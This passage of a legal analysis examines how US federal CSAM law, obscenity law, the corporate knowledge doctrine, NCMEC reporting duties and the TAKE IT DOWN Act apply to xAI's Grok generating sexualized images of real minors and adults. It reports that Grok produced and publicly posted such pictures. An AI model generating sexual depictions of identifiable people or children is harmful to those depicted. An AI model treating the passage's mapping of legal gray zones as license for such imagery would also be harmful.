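The Seventh Circuit affirmed Peterson's ruling on August 25, 2026. The government had tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's pictures had a link to interstate commerce, since he had downloaded the software from the internet and his computer had crossed state lines. The court answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscenity involving adults, but the court found that the decision had depended on the privacy of the home and not on who appeared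 in the films.

That left the question of whether the government had a strong enough reason to override the right. It offered four:

- offenders could use the pictures to groom children;
- looking at them could make abuse seem normal;
- banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM;
- AI pictures make it harder to prove that any picture shows a real child.

The Supreme Court had rejected all four in *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. It had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual pictures and abuse, but the panel said the government had only restated its old arguments. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but had to follow it because lower courts cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

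Lee also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for more guidance if a suitable case arose. The version published by Law.co includes two points that could matter in a later case. First, Justice Thomas had warned in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child, which could justify banning some lawful images. Lee noted that some experts think this has already happened. Second, he cited research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If AI models create a demand for real abuse images as training material, the market for AI pictures may harm real children, and the reasoning of *Osborne* could apply.

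The possession charge remains dismissed, and the other three can go forward. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) argues that the decision shows the Supreme Court needs to clarify this area of law. No petition for Supreme Court review of the case has been reported.

*Anderegg* binds courts only in the Seventh Circuit. It concerns keeping obscene pictures of invented children at home, and it does not create a right to make or share them.

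It may help a Grok user even less. Anderegg ran the model on his own laptop, while Grok makes a picture on a company's servers and sends it to the user over the internet. The Supreme Court has held that the right to keep obscenity at home does not include a right to receive it from others or move it across state lines. Prosecutors could therefore charge a Grok user with receiving the picture, as they did Seaton, or with producing it. Whether the company counts as a producer or possessor is a separate question.

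### Real minors in swimwear or transparent clothing

An ordinary picture of a real girl in a bikini is not CSAM, even if Grok made it from a photo in which she was fully dressed. Paragraph (C) covers pictures of an identifiable minor, which she is, but only if they show sexually explicit conduct, and this one does not. Her lack of consent makes no difference because consent is not part of the definition. Section 1466A does not cover the picture either, because it also requires sexually explicit conduct.

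The answer changes if the picture centers on her pubic area or puts her in a sexual pose. After *Knox*, swimwear is not a defense, and a prosecutor could use several of the *Dost* factors. The typed request may also help the prosecutor, because asking for a sexual pose would be good evidence of intent in the Ninth Circuit, where most of the cases are.

The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that the material must "in fact" meet the definition, so the defendant's belief that it does is not enough. If a user asked Grok for something sexual and got an unremarkable beach picture, the request should not make that picture CSAM, though the user might have attempted the offense, which is a separate charge.

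Transparent clothing makes the case stronger if it exposes the genital or pubic area, because that area is then effectively nude and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to put a child in such clothes. If the fabric exposes only her breasts, the picture probably falls outside the definition unless something else in it qualifies.

Because of these details, Bouchaud's description alone is not enough to classify the 30 pictures he found by hand. Some may be lawful and others may be CSAM. Classifying them would require viewing each picture and having proof of the person's age.

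### Real minors nude or in a sex act

A picture that shows a recognizable minor in a sex act is CSAM under paragraph (C), even if the act is simulated or the original photo was innocent. A morphed image with obvious flaws can still qualify if the child is recognizable, because the "indistinguishable" requirement applies only to paragraph (B).

Nude pictures without a sex act are harder to classify. A parent's photo of a toddler in the bath is not a lascivious exhibition, and a court would have to apply the same test to a picture from Grok. But a nudified school portrait lacks the bath photo's innocent explanation, because someone started with a picture of a clothed child and asked for a naked one. If the child's genitals or pubic area are visible, most courts would probably call the result lascivious without much difficulty, though a nude picture cropped at the waist might not qualify.

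The Tennessee plaintiffs' claim that their pictures show a lascivious exhibition is therefore plausible, but it depends on what each file shows. South Carolina Roe's pictures would also need to show a lascivious exhibition, because the statute does not cover the aftermath of a sexual act.

The federal ban on morphed images is fairly secure under the Constitution, especially for pictures that someone shared. Even the Eighth Circuit, which gave some morphed images First Amendment protection, upheld a conviction for distributing one. A user who kept a picture at home could try to combine *Anderson* with *Stanley*, but *Anderegg* would be little help because that ruling depended on there being no real child. *Osborne* allowed the government to ban possession at home to protect the children in the pictures, and a morphed image also shows a real child.

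### Photorealistic children who do not exist

Paragraph (B) appears to cover a photorealistic picture of an invented child if the picture shows the more explicit conduct on that paragraph's list. Prosecutors have good reason not to rely on it. Section 2252A gives the defendant a complete defense if no actual minor was used to make the picture, and the defendant can also challenge the paragraph's constitutionality under *Free Speech Coalition*.

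AI complicates the defense. A model like Grok learns from enormous numbers of photographs, some of which show real children, so a prosecutor could argue that every picture of a child it generates "uses" actual minors. That reading would make the defense almost never available for AI pictures, which is a reason to doubt that courts will accept it. They might accept it more readily if someone had trained a model on pictures of one particular child.

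Section 1466A is the safer charge for prosecutors because it applies even if investigators cannot tell whether the child is real. It makes producing or distributing an obscene picture of a minor a crime whether or not the child exists. A picture that is not obscene and shows no real child, such as one of an invented child in a bikini, is probably protected speech.

The law is least settled on private possession. In the Seventh Circuit, the government cannot punish someone for keeping such obscene pictures at home. The Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to the same possession offense in *United States v. Buie* (2019), but that defendant had asked the court to strike down the entire provision. *Anderegg* concerned only whether the provision could apply to one man's conduct at home, so the two decisions don't conflict.

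Some of the apparent children in the January counts may be adults who look young. If Grok made a sexual picture from a photo of a real 20-year-old, the picture is not a morphed image of a minor, however young she looks. It would be judged as an image of an adult, under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### Musk's remark about "naked underage images"

An image of a minor can be CSAM even if the child is not naked. The girls in *Knox* were not naked, and a picture of a clothed child in a simulated sex act can also meet the definition. Musk's statement on January 14, 2026 that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok therefore would not mean, even if true, that Grok had produced no CSAM. CyberScoop reported that even a small amount of clothing can determine whether a picture is illegal, but it was writing mainly about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and its point applies much less to the law on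 minors.

Bouchaud documented a public thread under a photo of an apparent teenager. If she was under 18 and the resulting picture showed a simulated sex act, it was CSAM whether or not she was naked.

Musk's phrase is also too broad in one respect, because a naked picture of a child is not always illegal. But it was much too narrow as a description of what xAI needed to look for, because searching Grok's output only for naked children would miss some of the pictures that federal law prohibits.

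Musk's statement covered only what he knew by mid-January, not everything Grok had made. If Jane Doe 4 proves that her stepfather used Grok to make explicit images of her as a child, then Grok did make pictures of the most serious kind.

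## Whether a company can commit the federal offences

A corporation can commit any of the federal CSAM offenses. Federal statutes ordinarily count companies as "persons", and Congress clearly had them in mind when it wrote these offenses. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines "organization" as a person other than an individual. Under Section 2251, the production offense, any organization that commits a violation "shall be fined" (UNODC, *Database of Legislation*). A court can fine a company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. It can't imprison a company, but it can imprison any employee who took part.

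xAI's acts are easier to prove than its state of mind. Its software makes the pictures, its servers send them out, and @Grok posts some of them publicly. But nearly all of these offences apply only to someone who acts "knowingly", and usually nobody at xAI sees a picture before the user does.

### Whose knowledge counts

In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), a case about a company that had sold films of an underage actress, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" requires a defendant to know both that the material is sexual and that it shows a minor. The Court reached this reading partly for constitutional reasons. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it had reversed a bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that punished shops for stocking obscene books even if the owner did not know their contents. It feared that booksellers would then sell only what they had read. xAI can make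 a similar argument about a model that produces hundreds of thousands of pictures a day.

Courts look for guilty knowledge in people, so a prosecutor is unlikely to succeed by arguing that Grok itself "knew" because it processed a request that described a child. A model can process a word like "schoolgirl" without anyone at the company learning of it. The @Grok account also posted admissions that Grok had altered pictures of girls, but these aren't evidence of what xAI knew unless an employee read them.

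Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its managers had arranged. Under the rule that developed from that case, a company is criminally liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee does not have to be senior, so a company could be liable if a single content moderator recognizes a picture as CSAM and leaves it online.

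Courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what several employees know. For example, one employee might know that a user keeps asking for sexual pictures, while another knows that the girl in the source photo is 14. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury add up employees' knowledge. The D.C. Circuit rejected this method in a 2010 fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it could make a company liable for a deception that no individual had understood. The D.C. Circuit's approach seems better suited to a crime this serious, though it favors companies that divide the work so finely that no employee knows all the relevant facts.

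The best way to prove xAI's knowledge may be through the workers who reviewed explicit content for Grok, whom Business Insider interviewed in 2025. If one of them recognized a particular picture as CSAM while doing that job, a court could attribute that knowledge to xAI, even if the worker was a contractor.

### Producing, distributing and possessing a picture

Section 2251 is the most serious of these offenses, with a minimum of 15 years in prison for an individual, but it applies least well to Grok. The U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2025) requires that the offender involve a child, such as by employing, using or persuading her, to have her engage in sexually explicit conduct for the purpose of producing a picture of it. When Grok alters a photograph of a girl who was doing something innocent, no real child engages in such conduct.

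Prosecutors could argue that xAI "uses" the girl by using her photo. The Seventh Circuit rejected a more plausible version of this argument in *United States v. Howard* (2020), which concerned videos of a man's sexual conduct beside a sleeping, clothed child. The court held that the child herself must engage in the conduct. Other courts have read the section more broadly, but a real child was present in those cases.

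Section 2252 has the same limit. According to the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material involving the sexual exploitation of minors* (2020), it covers transporting, distributing, receiving and possessing a picture only if a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct to produce it. Section 2252A does not have this limit because it uses the broader definition of child pornography, which includes morphed images.

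Section 2252A(a)(7) is the offense that most closely describes what Grok does. It punishes anyone who "knowingly produces with intent to distribute, or distributes" child pornography that is "an adapted or modified depiction of an identifiable minor". "Producing" includes manufacturing, issuing and publishing, so when @Grok posts a picture, both making it and posting it could count as producing it. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison, with no minimum sentence.

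xAI has one argument about the wording. The general definition of a morphed image covers pictures that someone has "created, adapted, or modified", but paragraph (a)(7) leaves out "created". xAI could say that Grok generates a new picture instead of modifying an old one. That is not very convincing when a user supplies a photo and Grok keeps the girl's face and pose. It would be a better argument if Grok made a recognizable picture of a child star from a written description alone.

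Distribution under section 2252A(a)(2) has a heavier penalty. Sending a picture from a server to a user is distribution in the ordinary sense, and so is posting it on X. Leaving it up on X can also count. In *United States v. Budziak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a person distributes CSAM if he knowingly keeps it in a shared folder that others can access and someone downloads it. By that reasoning, a company that knows about an illegal post and leaves it up distributes the picture to each person who then opens it.

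The ban on receiving CSAM adds little to xAI's potential liability, because the user sends xAI a lawful photo and receives an illegal one back. xAI would receive CSAM only if the user uploaded some.

Having the finished file on its servers, even briefly, may not mean that xAI knowingly possesses it. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a man did not knowingly possess pictures his browser had saved automatically, because he did not know those copies existed. xAI knows that its servers keep pictures in general, but the files it has never looked at are still rather like the copies in Kuchinski's case. This would change if the plaintiffs in the August class action, which Law360 reported, could prove that xAI selected such pictures for training.

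The Tennessee plaintiffs also allege that xAI advertised features that would produce CSAM. Section 2252A punishes advertising only if the advertiser presents the material as showing a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, or as an obscene depiction of a minor. The posts about "spicy" mode, which showed adults, don't meet that requirement.

### General risk and particular pictures

By the first days of January 2026, xAI clearly knew that people were using Grok to sexualize photos of children. It had the August letter from child safety groups, and the engineer who answered a user's complaint on January 1 said the team was looking at tighter safeguards. The next day, according to the Tennessee *Class Action Complaint*, Musk responded to users discussing the many bikini pictures by posting "Poor Grok" with a laughing emoji. X's warning to users on January 3 strongly suggests that the company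 thought some of them were asking for illegal pictures.

All of this shows knowledge of a risk, but not of any particular picture. Much of it concerned bikinis, and a bikini alone usually doesn't make a picture illegal. The offenses cover knowingly producing, distributing or possessing particular material, and courts have given weight to that wording in recent civil cases.

The most relevant case is *Doe v. Apple* (2025), from the same federal district in California as the Tennessee teenagers' suit. The complaint alleged that Apple had been "willfully blind" to CSAM that users stored on iCloud with encryption that Apple could not unlock. Goldman's *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* explains that the judge found this insufficient because the complaint did not allege that Apple knew of the five specific videos sent to the plaintiff. The judge relied on *Does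 1-6 v. Reddit* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a website does not take part in sex trafficking merely by turning a blind eye to it.

A federal court in Alabama was more receptive to victims in *Doe v. MG Freesites*, where it refused to end a class action against Pornhub's owner before trial. Goldman calls the case an outlier, and most of the argument was about immunity. The evidence was also stronger than a general warning, because the court found that Pornhub made thumbnails of the videos and created and edited tags related to CSAM.

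xAI's position is somewhere between the two. Apple could not see the encrypted files, whereas xAI has access to each picture as Grok makes it. On the other hand, nobody has shown that xAI's staff labeled or promoted illegal pictures in the way the Alabama court described.

Prosecutors could try to prove knowledge through willful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent. Under the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness is not enough. The plaintiffs' best evidence is the system prompt about the words "teenage" and "girl", if it governed the image generator, because an instruction not to infer a person's age looks more deliberate than a weak filter.

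xAI's filters affect this argument in two ways. A company that screens every output for CSAM, as xAI says it now does, is hardly avoiding the truth. But if a classifier gave a picture a high score for child abuse and the system delivered it anyway, the log would be very damaging. It would still leave open whether a score that no employee read amounts to knowledge.

Press reports and complaints can give a company knowledge of a particular picture if they are specific enough. A journalist who sends the company a link to one illegal post and asks for comment has told it about that post, but a newspaper's estimate that Grok made thousands of such pictures does not identify any of them. Oregon's point that some pictures stayed on X for a week after CCDH identified them would matter more if CCDH had reported each one to X. Internal warnings could be the best evidence of knowledge, but the Tennessee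 plaintiffs had to rely on public posts because they sued before they could demand xAI's records.

### Helping a user commit the crime

If the user is the main offender, prosecutors could charge xAI with aiding and abetting. Federal law punishes a person who aids a crime as if that person had committed it. Prosecutors would have to prove that xAI did something to assist the crime and intended it to succeed, so this charge would not easily avoid the requirement of knowledge.

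The Supreme Court has made it harder to hold businesses that serve the public liable for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the Islamic State use their services. The companies knew the group used them, and their algorithms recommended its content. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had treated the group like any other user and had no meaningful connection to the attack. The case was civil, but the Court drew on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

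Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. Mexico said the makers knew that some dealers broke the law and kept supplying them. The Court found that Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales the makers had assisted, and that failing to police dealers did not show the makers wanted the sales. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a copyright case, the Court held that an internet provider was not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music.

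These decisions help xAI defend its general conduct, because most of Grok's pictures are lawful and its loose safeguards resemble the gun makers' failure to supervise. But Grok makes the illegal picture itself, whereas Twitter did not plan the Islamic State's attack, so a court might find xAI's participation much closer than that of any of those defendants. The court would still need evidence that someone at xAI intended to help.

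A case about one known user would be stronger. *Smith & Wesson* distinguished *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use. The nearest equivalent is the allegation about Jane Doe 4's stepfather, whom xAI reported to NCMEC. If employees understood what he was doing and let Grok keep filling his requests, xAI's position would be closer to the drug company's than to Twitter's.

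### What victims can claim

Victims can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. Under section 2255, the damages provision of Masha's Law, the plaintiff must have been the victim of a listed federal crime "while a minor" and have suffered personal injury as a result. The listed crimes include those in sections 2251, 2252 and 2252A. She recovers either her actual losses or the fixed $150,000, plus lawyers' fees, and the court may add punitive damages. Congress removed the time limit in 2022, so a girl whose picture Grok altered in January could sue decades from now, unless an earlier settlement or judgment ended her claim.

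The statute does not require a conviction. Dean Boland, for example, had to pay the two girls in his courtroom exhibits even though an agreement with the government had spared him prosecution. The plaintiff has to prove each element of the crime, but only that it is more likely true than not. In a suit against xAI, that means:

- the picture meets the federal definition of CSAM;
- xAI produced, distributed or possessed it;
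- xAI did so knowingly;
- the plaintiff was a victim of that violation and suffered an injury, which can be emotional or reputational.

The lower standard of proof helps with disputed facts, but it does not change what xAI has to have known.

The Tennessee plaintiffs ask for $150,000 per violation, but the wording reads more naturally as one payment per victim, because it gives the fixed sum to the person who sues as an alternative to all the losses "such person sustains". On that reading, Jane Doe 4's fixed damages would be $150,000 in total, however many pictures her stepfather made. She could recover more by proving larger actual losses or winning punitive damages.

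The words "while a minor" may also rule out some claims. If someone altered an adult's childhood photo last year, she was arguably not a victim while she was a minor, even if the resulting picture is CSAM. That could affect Ashley St. Clair, and also Jane Doe 4 if she was over 18 when her stepfather made the pictures. A court might instead hold that the child in the photo is the victim, whatever her age now.

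Section 2252A(f) provides a second way to sue, without that problem. It is open to "any person aggrieved" by a violation of section 2252A or of the obscenity law, section 1466A, which is not listed in section 2255. According to the U.S. Code, the court can award compensation, punitive damages and legal costs, and order the conduct to stop. The law sets no fixed sum, so the plaintiff has to prove what the harm was worth. Parents might try to sue too, though a court would have to decide whether "aggrieved" covers them.

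Neither section mentions aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that courts should not assume a federal civil statute covers people who help someone else violate it. Plaintiffs can reply that a person who aids a federal crime is guilty of the crime itself, and so has committed the "violation" that section 2255 requires. They would be safer proving that xAI itself was the producer or distributor.

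The need for specific knowledge also makes a class action harder. The Tennessee plaintiffs' complaint lists questions that they say all class members share, such as whether xAI knew that Grok could make CSAM of real minors and whether it knew that users were doing this. Evidence about those questions would be the same for everyone. But if each girl must show that xAI knew about her own picture, the answers will differ, and a judge may refuse to let thousands of claims proceed together.

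The trafficking claim has a lower knowledge requirement. Section 1595 allows a victim to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was engaged in sex trafficking. "Should have known" would cover a company that ignored obvious warnings, which explains why the plaintiffs included the claim.

However, they face two obstacles. First, nobody alleges that the girls took part in a commercial sex act. Second, if Section 230 protects xAI, its exception for trafficking claims applies only when the company's own conduct violates the criminal trafficking law, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Reddit*. The plaintiffs could then no longer rely on the "should have known" standard. Another Californian court dismissed a trafficking claim over CSAM on pornography sites for this reason in 2025, according to Goldman's account of *Doe v. Webgroup Czech Republic*.

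### The duty to report

Section 2258A requires an online provider to report an apparent CSAM offense to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. A provider here is a company that offers the public electronic communications or remote storage and processing. X is plainly a provider. xAI probably is too, since Grok processes users' files on its servers, and xAI already files reports.

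The reporting duty covers generated pictures. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* refers to apparent violations of section 2252A that involve child pornography, which includes morphed images and photorealistic pictures of children who may not exist. It does not list section 1466A, so providers do not have to report an obscene cartoon of a child. They may report a planned or imminent offense but don't have to. Depending on the facts, a request that Grok refused might fall under that option, or might itself be an apparent attempt that xAI must report.

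The section expressly says that providers need not monitor users or scan their files for CSAM. This gives a company some incentive to look less, because it can't have actual knowledge of something it never finds. The Tennessee plaintiffs accuse xAI of failing to report violations it "suspected", but a suspicion that Grok was producing CSAM somewhere is not actual knowledge of an apparent offense.

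The wording of the law also weakens their more specific accusation, that xAI left the generated pictures and an internet address out of its report on Jane Doe 4's stepfather. The section leaves the contents of a report, including both of those items, to the provider's "sole discretion", so xAI could have filed a nearly useless report without breaking the rule on contents.

The law requires xAI to report facts that indicate an offense, and an ordinary photo of a sleeping child does not indicate one. If xAI knew about the explicit pictures and sent only that photo, the plaintiffs can argue that it never made the required report.

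A provider that files a report must preserve the report's contents for a year, along with reasonably accessible files that give context about the reported material or person. xAI should therefore still have any generated pictures it could reasonably retrieve when it filed the February report. Another section protects providers from most claims and charges over handling material for this purpose, so keeping those copies securely is not a new possession offense.

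A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. For smaller providers, the maximums are $600,000 and $850,000. Before 2024 the first fine could not exceed $150,000, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Only the attorney general can enforce this section of the Code directly.

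Victims can sometimes use the duty to report to NCMEC indirectly. In the leading case, *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two boys alleged that in 2020 Twitter (now X) reviewed a report about a sexual video of them and left the video up for days. The Ninth Circuit let them pursue a negligence claim over the company's delay in reporting the video to NCMEC. The Tennessee plaintiffs make a similar claim against xAI, but the boys had a clear advantage because they had sent Twitter the video's location and received a reply.

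### The Justice Department's position

As far as public reports show, the Justice Department has not charged xAI or any other model developer with a CSAM offense. In January 2026, a spokesperson said the department would aggressively prosecute anyone who produced or possessed AI-generated CSAM, wording that could cover a company.

The Justice Department's record so far suggests that it is more likely to prosecute users than companies. It prosecuted Steven Anderegg for pictures he allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, and did not charge Stability AI. When it has acted against large websites, it has tended to bring charges over the money they received. In 2023 it charged Aylo, Pornhub's parent company, with accepting the proceeds of sex trafficking, and agreed to drop the case after three years if Aylo paid more than $1.8 million and accepted a monitor.

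At least one state has punished a company for ignoring a warning about CSAM. BuffNET, an internet provider in New York, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2001 and was fined $5,000 after it kept carrying a newsgroup despite being told that the group contained CSAM. The case is old and ended in a plea, so it settles little about federal law, but it shows the kind of evidence prosecutors would want, such as a warning that the company ignored.

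### One picture before and after a report

Suppose a user replies to a 15-year-old girl's post and asks @Grok to alter her photo. Grok generates a morphed image that clearly meets the federal definition, and @Grok posts it at 9 p.m. Nobody at either company has looked at it.

At that point, the user has probably committed a crime. xAI has produced and distributed the picture in the ordinary sense of those words, but without knowing what it shows. The August letter and the news coverage prove that xAI knew this could happen. Under the reasoning in *Doe v. Apple*, that general knowledge is not enough, and prosecutors would need strong evidence of willful blindness. Neither company has a duty to report a picture it doesn't know about.

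At 10 p.m. the girl's mother reports the post to X and gives her daughter's age. While the report is unread, X can still argue that nobody there knows about the picture. At 11 p.m. a moderator opens the report, believes the mother and recognizes the picture as CSAM. The moderator's knowledge now counts as X's, because the moderator gained it on the job. X must report the picture to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. If it removes the post promptly, it has a good answer to a possession charge, since federal law protects those who report such material and those who quickly destroy or report fewer than three images.

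If X leaves the picture up until morning, it knowingly possesses CSAM and knowingly distributes it to people who open the post overnight. The girl would have a much stronger claim under section 2255 for those hours than for the first two.

Grok finished making the picture at 9 p.m., so nothing the moderator or anyone else learned later can turn that act into knowing production. The moderator's knowledge is also not automatically attributed to xAI, which is a separate company from X. Prosecutors would have to show that the moderator also worked for xAI or passed the report on to someone who did.

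Suppose X does pass it on, and an xAI employee reads it but leaves the user's account alone. The next day, the user asks for another picture from the same photo, and Grok makes one. Nobody at xAI has seen the new picture, so the company can still say it did not know about it. But the company knew who the user was, which girl he had targeted and what Grok had made for him the night before. A jury could reasonably conclude that it had chosen not to find out what he would ask for next.

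## How the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to xAI and X

CSAM law does not cover pictures of adults, who appeared in most of what @Grok posted in January. The main federal law for those pictures is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish a non-consensual intimate image and requires certain platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

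IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately and its removal duty a year later, on May 19, 2026. The criminal provisions therefore cover pictures published during the January surge, but X did not break the removal duty that month, however slowly it responded to complaints.

### The crime of publishing an intimate image

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to use an "interactive computer service" to "knowingly publish" an authentic intimate image or a digital forgery of an identifiable person. "Interactive computer service" covers most online applications and services, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. A digital forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

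If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or other harm.

For an authentic picture, prosecutors must prove that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person shown reasonably expected privacy when the picture was made or obtained. They do not have to prove lack of consent as such.

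To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of a minor, prosecutors must show that the person intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. They do not have to prove harm or lack of consent.

The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison for a picture of an adult and three for one of a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. A threat involving an authentic picture carries the same maximum as publishing it. The maximum for a threat involving a forgery is 18 months for a picture of an adult and 30 months for one of a minor. A man who made a nude picture of a colleague in Grok's app and used it to blackmail her could be guilty without publishing it.

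After a conviction for publishing, the court must order the defendant to pay restitution to the victim and forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime.

In one respect, the Act makes it easier to charge a company over a picture of an adult than over one of a child. For an adult, the harm requirement is met if the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it, so prosecutors could meet it even though Grok's software has no intent to hurt anyone. The offense for minors requires intent, so prosecutors would have to show that xAI itself wanted to degrade the child or arouse someone. They could point out that xAI sold "spicy" mode as adult entertainment, but xAI could answer that it had told Grok not to make sexual pictures of children.

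### Why most bikini pictures fall outside the Act

The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law on leaked pictures that the DEFIANCE Act would expand. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a picture of an identifiable person is intimate if it shows any of the following:

- uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered "post-pubescent female nipple";
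- sexual fluids on the person's body or coming from it;
- the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

(Congress put the third item in the middle of the clause about fluids, which makes no grammatical sense. Courts will probably treat it as a separate item.)

An ordinary picture of an adult in a bikini or underwear shows none of these things, so it is not an intimate image, however realistic or humiliating it is. The Act does not make it a crime to publish such a picture or require X to remove it. The same is true of most images of the first type, and so of much of what @Grok posted. The San José class action began with a picture of a South Carolina woman in a revealing bikini, which the Act would probably not cover either if Grok posted it today.

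Some pictures of clothed adults may still qualify as intimate images. CCDH's count included people covered in fluid meant to look sexual, and the second item in the definition does not require nudity. A bikini picture could qualify if a reasonable viewer would take the fluid for semen. A jury would have to decide the ambiguous cases.

It is harder to say whether the Act applies to pictures of people in transparent clothing. A prosecutor could argue that a nipple visible through the fabric is effectively "uncovered", and a defendant could reply that the fabric still covers it. Courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, so a prosecutor who brought charges over these pictures would risk losing.

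A more ambitious argument is that a bikini picture of an adult with the camera focused on her crotch could also be an intimate image. The definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from CSAM law, and under *Knox* it can cover someone who is wearing clothes. Courts would probably hesitate to accept this argument, because *Knox* was about protecting children.

### Nude pictures of adults

The Act was written for the second type of image, which shows a real adult nude or in a sex act. A picture can be a forgery even if Grok invented the body under a woman's clothes, because the term includes pictures made by "adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering" an authentic one.

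A picture must look real to count as a digital forgery under the Act. An obvious cartoon does not qualify, and a picture with glaring flaws may not either. It is unclear how much realism courts will require. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, sent a woman fake pictures that looked glossy and showed a body that did not resemble hers. Strahler pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, so no court had to decide whether such flaws could exclude a picture from the Act.

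When @Grok posts a nude picture of a woman on X directly under a request to undress her, every reader of the thread knows the picture is fake. A defendant could also argue, then, that nobody who viewed the post "as a whole" would mistake the picture for an authentic one.

The better reading is that the test applies to the picture, not its caption. Otherwise anyone could escape the Act by writing "fake" under a perfect forgery. People can also save a picture and repost it without the caption or the rest of the thread.

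Two of the other elements matter mainly when the picture shows a famous woman. A defendant might argue that an actress who has done a nude scene had already exposed what the picture shows, or that a fake of a politician is a matter of public concern. Neither argument is strong when the picture is an ordinary sexual deepfake, because the actress never exposed herself in the invented scene and voters learn nothing from a fake image of a politician's body. In any case, few of the pictures that @Grok posted showed public figures.

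### Pictures of minors that are not CSAM

Congress excluded CSAM and the obscene depictions covered by section 1466A from the Act's publishing offenses. The CSAM laws and section 1466A carry much heavier penalties, so they remain the right charges for most images of the fourth type, which show a real minor nude or in a sex act.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Act covers exploitative content involving children that may fall outside existing CSAM definitions. A picture of a topless 16-year-old is usually not CSAM, but it is an intimate image under the Act. So is a nudified school portrait that shows the girl's genitals, even if a jury decides that the picture is not lascivious. The Act's definition depends only on whether that part of the body is uncovered.

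A defendant charged under the Act could in theory avoid conviction on that charge by arguing that the picture was CSAM. Few would want to make that argument, and prosecutors can guard against it by charging both offenses as alternatives.

The third type, a picture of a real minor in a bikini, is not an intimate image unless something else in it meets the definition, and the same is true of a bikini picture of an adult. If the clothing is transparent, it is unclear, as it is for adults, whether the body under it counts as "uncovered".

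If a picture is made from a childhood photo of someone who is now an adult, it may fall under the Act's offense for pictures of adults. CSAM law covers someone who was under 18 in the source photo, but the Act's offense for minors covers a person who "is a minor". If a user made a nude picture from a childhood photo of Ashley St. Clair and it was not CSAM, prosecutors would probably have to charge it as a picture of an adult.

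### Whether xAI publishes what Grok makes

Criminal liability under the Act appears to target users who post pictures rather than platforms, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025). But xAI's own account posted the January pictures.

xAI publishes those pictures in the ordinary sense of the word, since they appear under Grok's name where anyone on X can see them. The company could argue that @Grok is a tool and that the user is the publisher, just as a customer, not the copy shop, publishes a leaflet. But unlike a copy shop, Grok creates the pictures itself and distributes them to the public under its own name.

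Proving knowledge is the bigger obstacle to prosecuting xAI. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), an identity theft case, the Supreme Court explained that "knowingly" ordinarily applies to everything in the phrase that follows it. On that reading, prosecutors would have to prove that xAI knew it was publishing a forgery of a real, identifiable person. If @Grok posted the picture automatically and no employee had seen it, they would have the same difficulty proving knowledge as under CSAM law.

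It is less certain whether xAI must also have known that the woman did not consent. Congress made lack of consent an element of the offense for forgeries without specifying whether the publisher must have known about it, although in the offense for authentic pictures it did specify what the publisher knew or should have known about her privacy. Prosecutors could therefore argue that they need to prove only that she did not consent, not that xAI knew this. A court might still require knowledge, since publishing a nude picture with the person's consent is usually legal.

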